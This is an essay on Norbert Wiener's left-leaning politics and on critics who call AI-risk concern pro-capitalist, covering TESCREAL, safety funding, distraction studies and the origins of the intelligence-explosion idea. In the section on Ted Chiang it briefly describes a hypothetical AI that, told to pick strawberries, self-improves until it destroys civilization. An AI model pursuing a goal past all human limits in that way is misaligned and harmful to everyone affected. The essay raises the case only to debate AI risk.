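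Wiener's dislike of patents probably owed something to his own experience. Around 1930 he and his student Yuk Wing Lee invented an adjustable electrical network for correcting signals. In his memoir, Wiener describes the steps:

1. Lee built a working model for a research company tied to the film industry, but business was bad and the rights came back to the inventors.
2. Lee then found a buyer in Bell Telephone Laboratories and saw the invention through the Patent Office, which Wiener found unbearably tedious.
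3. Bell never used it. Wiener believed that the company had only wanted to hold the patent "in terrorem" against its competitors.
4. As the patent's seventeen years ran out, radio and television firms suddenly became curious about it.

Wiener added that a private person without money can do little to enforce a patent. If so, he had little choice but to sell to a company that could afford lawyers, and the company could then keep the invention off the market. This is a reasonable complaint about large corporations, but he did sell, and he objected to what Bell did with the patent after buying it.

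Wiener was angrier about the treatment of Oliver Heaviside, an English physicist who worked out in the 1880s how to make speech travel clearly over long telephone lines. Michael Pupin of Columbia University later patented a way of doing it with coils. AT&T bought the patent and Pupin got rich, while Heaviside stayed poor. The mathematician Philip Davis, who had sat in on Wiener's lectures, retells the story in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius* (Davis 2005), a review of a Wiener biography. He says Heaviside had patented the idea, but Heaviside had published it without a patent. The story suited Wiener so well because it was about a scientist who shared his work and a company that profited from it.

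Wiener spent years on this story. He tried to interest Orson Welles in it in 1941, according to an earlier review, *Modesty Is Not a Virtue* (Davis, 1995). He took Heaviside's side in *Invention*, a short book that he finished in June 1954 and then abandoned, returning the publisher's advance. MIT Press published it in 1993, after an archivist found the manuscript among his papers. In 1959 he turned the story into a novel, *The Tempter*, which he hoped Hollywood would film, but Hollywood wasn't interested.

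AT&T is the villain, but the victim, Heaviside, is a neglected genius rather than a badly paid worker. Davis observes that Wiener concentrated in *Invention* on the individual creator, whose best ideas he called "acts of Grace", and offered no general theory of invention and society. A conservative who believed in rewarding talent could have been just as angry on Heaviside's behalf.

### Megabuck science

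In January 1958, Wiener attacked large, expensive, administered research, which he called "megabuck" science, in The New Republic. Time reported a talk he gave on the same theme at Wabash College in Indiana. He repeated his old complaint about wartime secrecy, but added that administrators had also divided up the work because many of the young scientists weren't ready to work alone. Commercial firms were already becoming more secretive to stay ahead of competitors. He said employers now measured a scientist by how much money he spent.

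In the memoir, Wiener blamed the profit motive as well. A discovery may take fifty years to lead to anything practical, and by then the people who paid for it will probably get nothing. He compared science to a grove of sequoias, which nobody could afford to grow as a business. In a world bound by profit, he thought, we would cut the trees down and leave a wasteland.

A little arithmetic shows why. At 5 percent interest, $1 million due in fifty years is worth

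$1,000,000 / 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $87,000

today. Wiener said that some of Leibniz's ideas were only now finding industrial uses, after about 250 years. A million dollars due in 250 years is worth about $5. No company can justify much research on that basis.

Unlike many people on the left, Wiener didn't trust the government to pay for science, because he thought its departments mainly wanted weapons. He looked instead to institutions that last for centuries, such as universities and academies, and he credited the Church with having started them. He guessed that fewer than five percent of scientists did ninety-five percent of the really original work, although he thought the rest were needed to keep standards high. He pitied young scientists who had to become "intellectual lackeys and clock punchers". These views are anti-corporate, but also rather old-fashioned and a bit elitist.

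Wiener's own funding was less pure than his principles might suggest. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose fortune came from a famous oil monopoly, paid for his physiological research with Arturo Rosenblueth. He could reasonably think that a foundation, being neither a corporation nor an army, left him free, but some of his independence still depended on that money.

### What did he think of Communism?

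In the closing pages of the 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that Communism deserved respect for its loyalties and for its insistence on "the dignity and the rights of the worker". He thought its main fault was its ruthless methods. Publishing this took some courage, since the Korean War began that year. But on the same pages he described the Communist Party and the Catholic Church as two rigid systems that were crushing freedom of opinion between them.

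His theoretical objection to the Soviet system came from cybernetics. A system that sends orders down and lets no information back up can't correct its mistakes. Davis says Wiener predicted that rigid, top-down governments like the Soviet one would face collapse. The Soviet Union did collapse, but not until 1991, 27 years after Wiener's death, and the Chinese Communist Party is still in power. Wiener criticized non-Communists on the same grounds. In 1950 he attributed the ideal of one-way orders to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government".

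He got a closer look at Soviet officials in India, where he went on a lecture tour in the winter of 1953–54 and stayed in the same hotels as a delegation of Soviet scientists. Wiener proposed that they talk freely about science and avoid politics, which worked well for a while. Then translators and other staff arrived from the consulate and the embassy. Wiener thought they were really policemen. Scientists who had been chatting with him in good English now spoke almost nothing but Russian, with an interpreter listening from a nearby chair. When the delegates took a prominent part in a meeting of Friends of China, Wiener, who knew some Chinese, teased them for not knowing a word of it.

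By 1956 Wiener was writing that the Soviet government shared "an extremely strong conspiratorial nature" with the Nazis. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books says that Wiener found Marxist ideology as destructive of human values as free-market ideology, and that he told the Russians science must be free of political restraints. This account is a little too even-handed for Wiener's views in 1950, when he thought Communists at least had ideals. But he was never a Marxist. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, says that Wiener saw life as a struggle, but not a class struggle.

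### The FBI and Dirk Struik

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suspected him anyway. Davis's account follows the biography by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, two journalists who used declassified documents and family papers. It dates the FBI's hostility to 1947–1954. Davis thinks this hostility was almost inevitable, because Wiener held these views openly and corresponded with scientists worldwide whatever their politics. It eased after the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy at the end of 1954. Vallée (2006), a French cyberneticist who knew Wiener in those years, recalls in the review *Dark Hero of the Information Age* hearing that people considered Wiener "pink" and not "red".

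"Pink" seems about right. The file itself proves very little, since the FBI investigated plenty of ordinary liberals.

Dirk Struik, Wiener's colleague in the MIT mathematics department, was a real Marxist. The two had worked together in Europe, and MIT News reports that Wiener offered Struik a lectureship in 1926. Struik's summer job at Bell Laboratories later gave Wiener the idea for the invention he sold to Bell. According to Time's *The Struik Case*, an undercover FBI agent named Struik as an active Communist at the trial of eleven party leaders. Struik didn't hide his Marxism, but he denied belonging to the party. In 1951 Massachusetts charged him with conspiring to overthrow the government. According to MIT News, MIT suspended him with pay that September and took him back in May 1956, when the state dropped the charges.

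Wiener reportedly stood by Struik. In the memoir, which he finished in February 1955 while Struik was still suspended, Wiener called him "my Dutch friend, Struik". This is a small piece of evidence for his loyalty, because a cautious man would have left out the word "friend". But thirty years of friendship and a belief in academic freedom are enough to explain that loyalty, so we can't infer much from it about his opinion of Marxism.

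### The two editions

Most people today read *The Human Use of Human Beings* in its second edition, which came out near the end of the McCarthy years. The main political differences from the first are these:

| | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A protest against "this inhuman use of human beings" | The influence on modern life of Willard Gibbs, who brought probability into physics |
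| Chapter on progress | Long, with sections on shortages of oil, copper and tin, a possible energy crisis, and carcinogens in synthetic food | Much shorter, without these topics |
| Business managers | Thoroughly pessimistic | More hopeful, after two large meetings with them |
| Last pages | An attack on American conservatives, the FBI and loyalty oaths | Most of the criticism of America gone |

The lost ending is the angriest part of the book. Wiener accused conservatives of trying to make American capitalism supreme throughout the world. He called the FBI, in its new role as political censor, a worthy counterpart of the Soviet secret police. "Ourselves without faith, we presume to punish heresy," he wrote, arguing that America had borrowed the methods of the Church and the Party but had no belief of its own to justify them.

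To explain the cut, Heims points to the political atmosphere. In 1954 the government declared J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, a security risk. Heims isn't surprised that a publisher would then prefer a book about something other than capitalist misuse of technology. He adds that Wiener was busy with other projects and didn't concern himself much with the revision, though Wiener must have agreed to it. Heims misses the bluntness of the first edition but concedes that the second is tighter and better organized.

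This is plausible, but Heims gives no letter or memo showing that anybody asked for the political cuts. Some of the cuts, such as the pages on synthetic food, look like ordinary editing. A good deal of dangerous material also survived in the second edition. Wiener still accused industrialists of taking all the profit out of an industry and leaving the damage to the public. He also objected to treating information as a commodity, and wrote that it was becoming "more and more perilous" to question the doctrine behind it. So the revision cut much more of his attack on the government than of his attack on business.

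The second edition therefore understates how angry Wiener was in 1950. But he was probably sincere in being more hopeful about managers in it, since he repeated that view in his memoir two years later.

### Was he a utopian?

Wiener came closest to techno-utopianism in his views on India. He thought the country had excellent scientists but few skilled technicians and an enormous number of unskilled workers. If it industrialized in the usual way, it would add slums like those of nineteenth-century Manchester to its existing poverty. An automatic factory needs only some engineers and a small group of skilled maintenance workers, and India could train them within decades, so it might skip the worst stage of industrialization.

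Wiener had told American workers that they couldn't compete with mechanical slaves, and unskilled Indian workers would have been in an even weaker position. He argued that a lack of goods causes even more misery than unemployment does. But more goods would help people without jobs only if they could get them, and he didn't explain how they would. He did acknowledge that he might be wrong, and that rapid automation might foster worse evils than it cured.

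He had hopes for America as well. He thought most of the work that automatic factories would take over was inhuman, and he was pleased to hear hard-boiled engineering administrators talk about leisure in a way that reminded him of William Morris, the Victorian socialist. But he suspected people might waste the leisure, as he thought they had mostly wasted radio and the movies.

His general view of progress was much gloomier, and he based it on entropy, which measures disorder. If you put ten coins heads up in a box and shake it, they will almost certainly get mixed up, because only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has ten heads, while 252 have five. The second law of thermodynamics says that an isolated system drifts toward disorder in much the same way. Someone can keep the coins in order by repeatedly looking in the box and turning over any tails, but that takes information and effort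 from outside. Wiener thought living things and feedback machines maintain small enclaves of order in this way, while the universe as a whole becomes more disordered.

In the chapter "Progress and Entropy" he concluded that we are "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet", but that we should still keep our decency and values. He thought that the last four hundred years had been very unusual, and that Americans had mistaken them for the normal course of history. He compared Americans to the guests at the Mad Hatter's tea party, who move to the next seat when they have used up the food at their own. The March Hare changes the subject when Alice asks what will happen when they come back to the beginning.

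The physics doesn't really support the politics. The universe will take many billions of years to run down, and a society could keep getting better for much of that time. Heims raises the further objection that physicists after Wiener found that order often arises by itself in systems far from equilibrium, so people may not have to fight nature for all of it. Wiener's point about oil and copper is much more relevant to human affairs, and the only thermodynamics it relies on is that the same oil can't be burned twice.

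But the chapter does show that he didn't expect technology to save anybody. He thought Americans lacked a sense of tragedy, unlike the Greeks, who knew that fire was a great gift and also that Prometheus suffered for stealing it. Wiener wrote that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and very little "know-what", meaning knowledge of what they wanted to achieve. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano because he liked the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music.

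### What to call him

Wiener was a man of the left, but he was not a Marxist and belonged to no political camp. He rejected profit as the measure of a technology's worth, sided with labor over automation, and opposed secrecy and concentrated power, whether generals, executives or party officials held it. He resigned from the National Academy of Sciences to keep his independence.

Adamson prefers the word "socialist", which fits Wiener's wish for a society that isn't based on buying and selling. It fits less well otherwise, because Wiener had no program for public ownership, and when he wrote to Reuther he was prepared to give his ideas to a decent company if the union didn't want them. He was "anti-corporate" in the sense that he didn't trust corporations to decide how people would live, but he didn't want to get rid of them. By the time of his memoir he was glad to lecture to their managers,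 and he thought some of them were listening.

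## What do critics mean by calling AI risk concern pro-capitalist?

Many critics who call AI risk concern capitalist would probably have liked Wiener's politics. Like him, they distrust large companies, dislike military funding and side with workers. But they think the fear of a machine escaping human control mostly helps the companies that build such machines.

Their charge runs together four claims, and a person can accept one of them without the others:

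| Claim | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Origins: the worry grew out of eugenics and transhumanism | The founders of AI safety took the worry from those movements | People with no tie to the movements reached it on their own |
| Interests: companies and billionaires pay for the worry, so they decide which risks get discussed | Researchers change their views when their funders change | People hold the view whoever is paying, or at a cost to themselves |
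| Effects: talk of extinction draws attention from present harms and helps large firms | Concern, money or laws for present harms shrink as the talk grows | Both grow together, and the talk leads to laws that large firms dislike |
| Content: the runaway machine is really a picture of the corporation | The fear depends on features that only companies have | The same danger appears where there are no private companies |

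### Where the worry came from

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are the best-known defenders of the claim about origins. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper criticizing large language models. Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. A digest of the paper by Globaia explains the seven movements roughly like this:

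- Transhumanism: people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become something more than human.
- Extropianism: a libertarian kind of transhumanism, dating from 1988, that hopes for intelligence and order to expand without limit.
- Singularitarianism: machines will soon improve themselves past human intelligence, and history will change too fast to follow.
- Cosmism: our descendants, including minds that run on computers, should spread through the universe and remake it.
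- Rationalism: a community that formed around the website LessWrong in 2009 to practice better reasoning, and that soon concluded AI was extremely important.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can.
- Longtermism: the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today, because so many people may live in it.

Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual work. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of the research institute that Gebru founded, they ask how AGI became such a dominant goal. Their answer goes like this:

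1. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe.
2. A responsible engineer would build something narrower, so the race to build AGI needs another explanation.
3. The explanation is a set of ideals that goes back to Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
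4. A fairly small group of people carried these ideals from one movement to the next, and then into the AI companies.
5. The companies now use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

The argument reaches AI risk concern only at its last step. Its first step is itself a safety worry, which Jaiswal (2025) puts near the top of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a short summary of the paper. According to Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Torres went further and argued in The Washington Post that a superintelligent machine could wipe us out. So Torres, who helped make the claim about origins, doesn't think those origins make the danger unreal.

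The historical evidence linking the founders of AI safety to the seven movements is fairly good. Globaia's digest lists Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made concern about AI risk respectable, under four of them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the first research institute devoted to the problem, under three. But thirteen of the eighteen people it names appear under only one, so much of the case for grouping the movements together depends on a few people.

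Gebru and Torres cite some ugly history, including messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic fear that less intelligent people have more children. Bostrom wrote in the same paper that such a change would be far too slow to matter, but the idea's inclusion still reflects the company he kept.

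Critics link AI risk concern to capitalism through the Extropians, who wanted free markets to steer the future, and through rich donors such as Peter Thiel. The science journalist Adam Becker makes a more direct link in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that tech billionaires believe in a kind of technological salvation, and that this belief is profitable because it turns every problem into one that a technology company should solve.

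Wiener isn't among the eighteen people the digest lists as members, but Gebru and Torres may still discuss him somewhere. Other critics certainly know about him, since Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry about AI risk to his 1960 paper. In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) follows the idea of extinction from the ancient Greeks to the present, so Torres doesn't think it began in California. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history by writers sympathetic to AI safety, looks back to Samuel Butler and Alan Turing. The claim about origins therefore fits the AI safety movement much better than it fits the worry itself.

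In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan objects that Torres mistakes shared premises for shared beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't kill everyone, so people should stop trying. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of sick children. Both assume that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from ours can spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but share assumptions about voting and free speech that would amaze a medieval peasant.

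Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig. If the same ideas produced both him and Yudkowsky, they can't explain why only Yudkowsky fears AI. This is a problem for anyone who uses TESCREAL to explain AI risk concern.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat boosters and doomers as holding two versions of the same view, because both groups tell the public that AI is all-powerful and inevitable. They are right that both groups describe it as powerful, but at least those doomers who want governments to ban it do not treat it as inevitable.

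Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts. Whether you worry more about AI or something like climate change depends on whether you believe AI might drive us extinct in 30 years. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths, which is plenty of reason to worry without counting future people. A one-in-a-billion chance means only 8 expected deaths, so to make it a top priority, you have to count people who don't exist yet, such as the 10⁵⁸ digital people Bostrom thinks the universe could hold. Gebru and Torres's criticism of longtermism therefore matters if the probability is tiny, but is mostly irrelevant if it is 1 percent. Brennan says hardly anyone in AI safety thinks it is tiny.

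The essay is weaker at the end, where Brennan dismisses Torres for rejecting economic growth and technological progress altogether. Torres may be wrong about growth, but that would not change the fact that Huxley ran the Eugenics Society.

The left-wing futurists James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites. But in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argue that the critics ignore the progressive wing of each of these philosophies. They returned to the subject in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast that also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

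A person can want a posthuman future without wanting capitalism. J. D. Bernal, the British crystallographer who in 1929 published a vision of people replacing their bodies with machinery and living in space, was a committed Communist. Gebru and Torres could correctly reply that Bernal's successors don't run the AI companies.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about all of the history, using it as a reason to think AI is safe would be a genealogical argument, which judges a belief by where it came from. The usual objection to such arguments is that a bad source can produce a true belief. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves.

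But origins can matter when we are relying on somebody's word. Let *R* be the claim that the risk is real, and let *B* be the fact that some group believes it. Probability theory gives a rule for how much the group's belief should move us:

odds on *R* after learning *B* = odds before × P(*B* if *R* is true) / P(*B* if *R* is false)

Suppose you think the risk has a 10 percent chance of being real, so the odds are 1 to 9. You then meet a group of clever people who believe in it. You think there is a 90 percent chance they would believe it if it were true, and a 30 percent chance if it were false. The first chance is three times the second, so your odds triple to 3 to 9, and your estimate rises to 25 percent.

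Suppose a critic then convinces you that these people had a 90 percent chance of believing in the risk whether or not it was real, because the belief fits their religion or their salaries depend on it. The fraction is now 90/90, or 1, so your estimate returns to 10 percent.

You don't go below 10 percent, though, because the critic has removed a reason to believe in the risk without giving you a reason to disbelieve it. If the group also gave you an argument you can check yourself, such as Wiener's point that a fast machine with a bad goal can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, you still have that argument.

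A genealogical argument therefore counts against a belief when it shows that people would have held it whatever the evidence. The history of TESCREAL doesn't clearly show this. In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, and he founded his institute in 2000 to help build it. He began to focus on its dangers a few years later. He was already a transhumanist before that change, so transhumanism alone doesn't explain it.

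How the field recruits and keeps people is better evidence of bias. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways the field spreads its ideas: online communities and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, says that people in AI safety have a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". People will probably be slow to give up their belief in the danger if holding it is part of being a good person in their circle and also part of getting a job.

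The same can happen among critics. An AI ethics researcher who said that people worried about AI risk had a point might also lose some friends. At least one of the competitions worked against bias. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk in either direction. The fund shut down when his exchange collapsed.

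### Who pays

The claim about interests is easier to check because funding leaves records. In the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Bordelon worried that the network would put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, crowd out other problems and benefit the AI companies it had ties to.

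Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calling the arrangement "a conflict of interest". The Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowships, replied that it pursued no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for ideology.

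That answer isn't very reassuring, because a program that advertises mainly among people who already worry about AI doesn't need to screen anybody to get fellows who share that worry. But it isn't clear whether Moskovitz stood to gain or lose money. If his fellows persuaded Congress to slow AI down, his shares in an AI company might well have lost value.

Some critics see commercial interests in the field's vocabulary. *The AGI Mythology*, from the research group AI Now Institute, argues that companies such as OpenAI revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Bender (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" itself a marketing term. She says John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it in 1955 to appeal to a funder and to distance themselves from Wiener's cybernetics.

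She is probably right about the grant proposal. But a name chosen to raise money can still refer to something real, and people did eventually build the machines.

It is also unusual to advertise a product by saying that it might kill the customer. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products. Critics answer that the warning makes AI look impressive, since only a very powerful machine could end the world. The journalist Karen Hao describes something like this in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. The company's "boomers" and "doomers" fought each other, but each side believed in AGI and thought it should be the one to control it. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires that took land and labor while claiming to bring civilization.

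*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a guide to the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, reports a version of the claim that doesn't involve paying anyone, which is that the focus on extinction is elitist. Rich people can buy their way out of most harms, so they notice only those that would hit everybody at once. This may well explain why some billionaires prefer AI safety over work on biased software. But poor people would die in a catastrophe too, so they have at least as much interest in preventing one.

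According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding, AI safety used to depend on a single big donor, Moskovitz, but government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety startups. If concern about AI risk had depended on Moskovitz's money, we would expect it to fade as other funders took over, but it has grown. This isn't decisive, because the people who advised Moskovitz in 2018 often advised the governments in 2023.

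The same analysis found that the amount of research on a topic rarely matches its funding. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, and grant figures don't count their salaries. So although the figure seems to weaken the idea that donors choose the topics, it may show that companies influence the research more than donors do, which is closer to the critics' original claim.

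### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hanna and Bender said much the same in Scientific American. Their examples of present harms include biased decisions about jobs and benefits, fake pornography and misinformation. El Louadi makes the strongest form of the charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), arguing that the existential-risk thesis "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

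Evidence that some people benefit from the thesis would not be enough to justify the word "functions" in that sentence, because people can benefit from things they don't cause, as umbrella makers benefit from rain. To show that distraction is the main function of the thesis, El Louadi would have to show that people spread it, or go on believing it, because it distracts.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated the dangers. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity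 to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe.

One result weakly supported the critics. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

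This is good evidence about members of the public who read a few headlines, but weak evidence about a Senate committee, which can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

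In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, the argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

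They found little support for any of it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also deny that attention is always fixed, but accept that there must be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from a data set may do nothing to prevent extinction.

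Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, so by the logic of the last section we should check their argument. Most of it holds up, but it rests on a few American examples, which can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. They are also too quick to say that there is no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first big investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015 partly because they were afraid of what Google would do with AGI, and some people who left OpenAI over safety then started Anthropic. ChatGPT surely attracted more money than any warning did, but OpenAI, which made it, was founded partly out of fear about AGI.

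I think this is much better evidence for the critics than the distraction argument. It suggests that people who were sincerely worried helped start the race they warned about.

AI risk concern may also affect people far from Washington. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats an earlier argument by one of its authors that the rich world's talk of existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy, with "colonial injustices as collaterals". Hao's book describes cases that fit, such as the Kenyan workers who read violent and sexual text for low pay so that OpenAI could train a filter. The workers did suffer, but OpenAI needed the filter to sell a chatbot, and would have needed one even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

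Some critics also suspect that large firms want strict safety rules because small firms can't afford them. If obeying a rule costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of sales for a company with $10 billion in sales, but half of sales for a startup with $10 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms. The bill that Newsom vetoed covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

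Worry about extinction doesn't seem to have displaced worry about corporate power among specialists either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5 percent and dangerous capabilities at 21.6 percent. Random choices would have given each risk an average of 12.5 percent.

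*Big bang, low bar* answers the Nature editorial on different grounds. As its title suggests, it argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low when the possible harm is enormous. I think the editors could accept that and still ask for more attention to present harms, which is probably what they should have asked for.

### Is the machine a picture of the corporation?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the most interesting of the four claims. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields.

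Chiang noticed that this machine behaves like a tech startup. It grows exponentially and crushes its competitors, but it lacks what he called "insight", the ability to step back and question what one is doing. Corporations lack it too. The people who run them are capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

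Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine, but that they reflected the people who had them rather than the machines. He wrote that it was tempting to call the warnings a deliberate ploy by companies that sell their users' data to advertisers. But in that case Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, and he was complacent about AI.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble the imagined AIs, since both pursue a goal and ignore everything else people care about, but he didn't see why this made the AIs less likely. He pointed out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, and nobody thinks this proves we can't build one.

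He was also suspicious of the psychological explanation, because almost any theory can be made to resemble the people who believe it. Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and some terrible things have happened in Hollywood, but it doesn't follow that global warming is a projection of Hollywood's guilty conscience.

Alexander was less convincing when he said that the tech community got interested later, and that the original theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago. Thiel was funding Yudkowsky's institute years before *Superintelligence* came out, and the original theory dates from well before Bostrom or Yudkowsky was born.

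Chiang's own comparison of corporations to machines weakens his argument more than anything in the reply does. He found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to conquer the world and yet never question its instructions. But people in corporations can question their instructions, and he says they do the damage anyway because of what the system rewards. If insight doesn't stop a company, there is little reason to expect it to stop a machine. Wiener compared organizations to machines long before Chiang did, and he feared both, which is the more natural conclusion.

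In 2021 Chiang argued more broadly, in an interview with Ezra Klein, that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism (the blog post *Ted Chiang* reprints the remarks). This describes many of those fears well. People afraid of losing their jobs to a chatbot are mainly afraid of what their employer will do with it.

It is a poor description of the strawberry machine, because the same thing happens without capitalism. In 1959, Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners measured their output in tons.

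## Did AI safety inherit its worries from Wiener?

Wiener anticipated AI safety's worries but was mostly not their source. The field's founders seem to have got their worries from the British mathematician I. J. Good, science fiction and one another, and they found Wiener later. The main exception is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who has turned one sentence of Wiener's 1960 paper into a standard statement of the alignment problem.

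None of this is certain, because people forget where they got an idea, or get it from somebody who never mentions the source. Citations, dates and copied wording all help. It also matters whether the later writer had the same version of the idea.

### I. J. Good

Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better machine. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science to machines. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

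Good first gave this as a lecture at IBM in December 1958, a year before Wiener spoke in Chicago, so he can't have taken it from Wiener's lecture. He could have taken some of it from Wiener's books or from their conversations. But he mentions Wiener only when discussing nerve cells, where he reports Wiener telling him that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had based their well-known model of the neuron on Wiener's unpublished work. Good was evidently willing to pass on Wiener's claims to credit, but he credits nobody for the intelligence explosion.

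The argument became famous in a later version. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

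He cited three works for this idea, all his own, the earliest of which was a 1951 book review. His bibliography has more than a hundred entries, including Samuel's checkers paper and a book by the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, but nothing by Wiener.

Good was also much more hopeful than Wiener. His paper begins by declaring that man's survival depends on building such a machine early. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million Keyneses, or

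10⁶ × £10¹¹ = £10¹⁷

though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". His career wouldn't have appealed to Wiener either. The title page of the 1959 lecture gives his employer as the Royal Naval Scientific Service.

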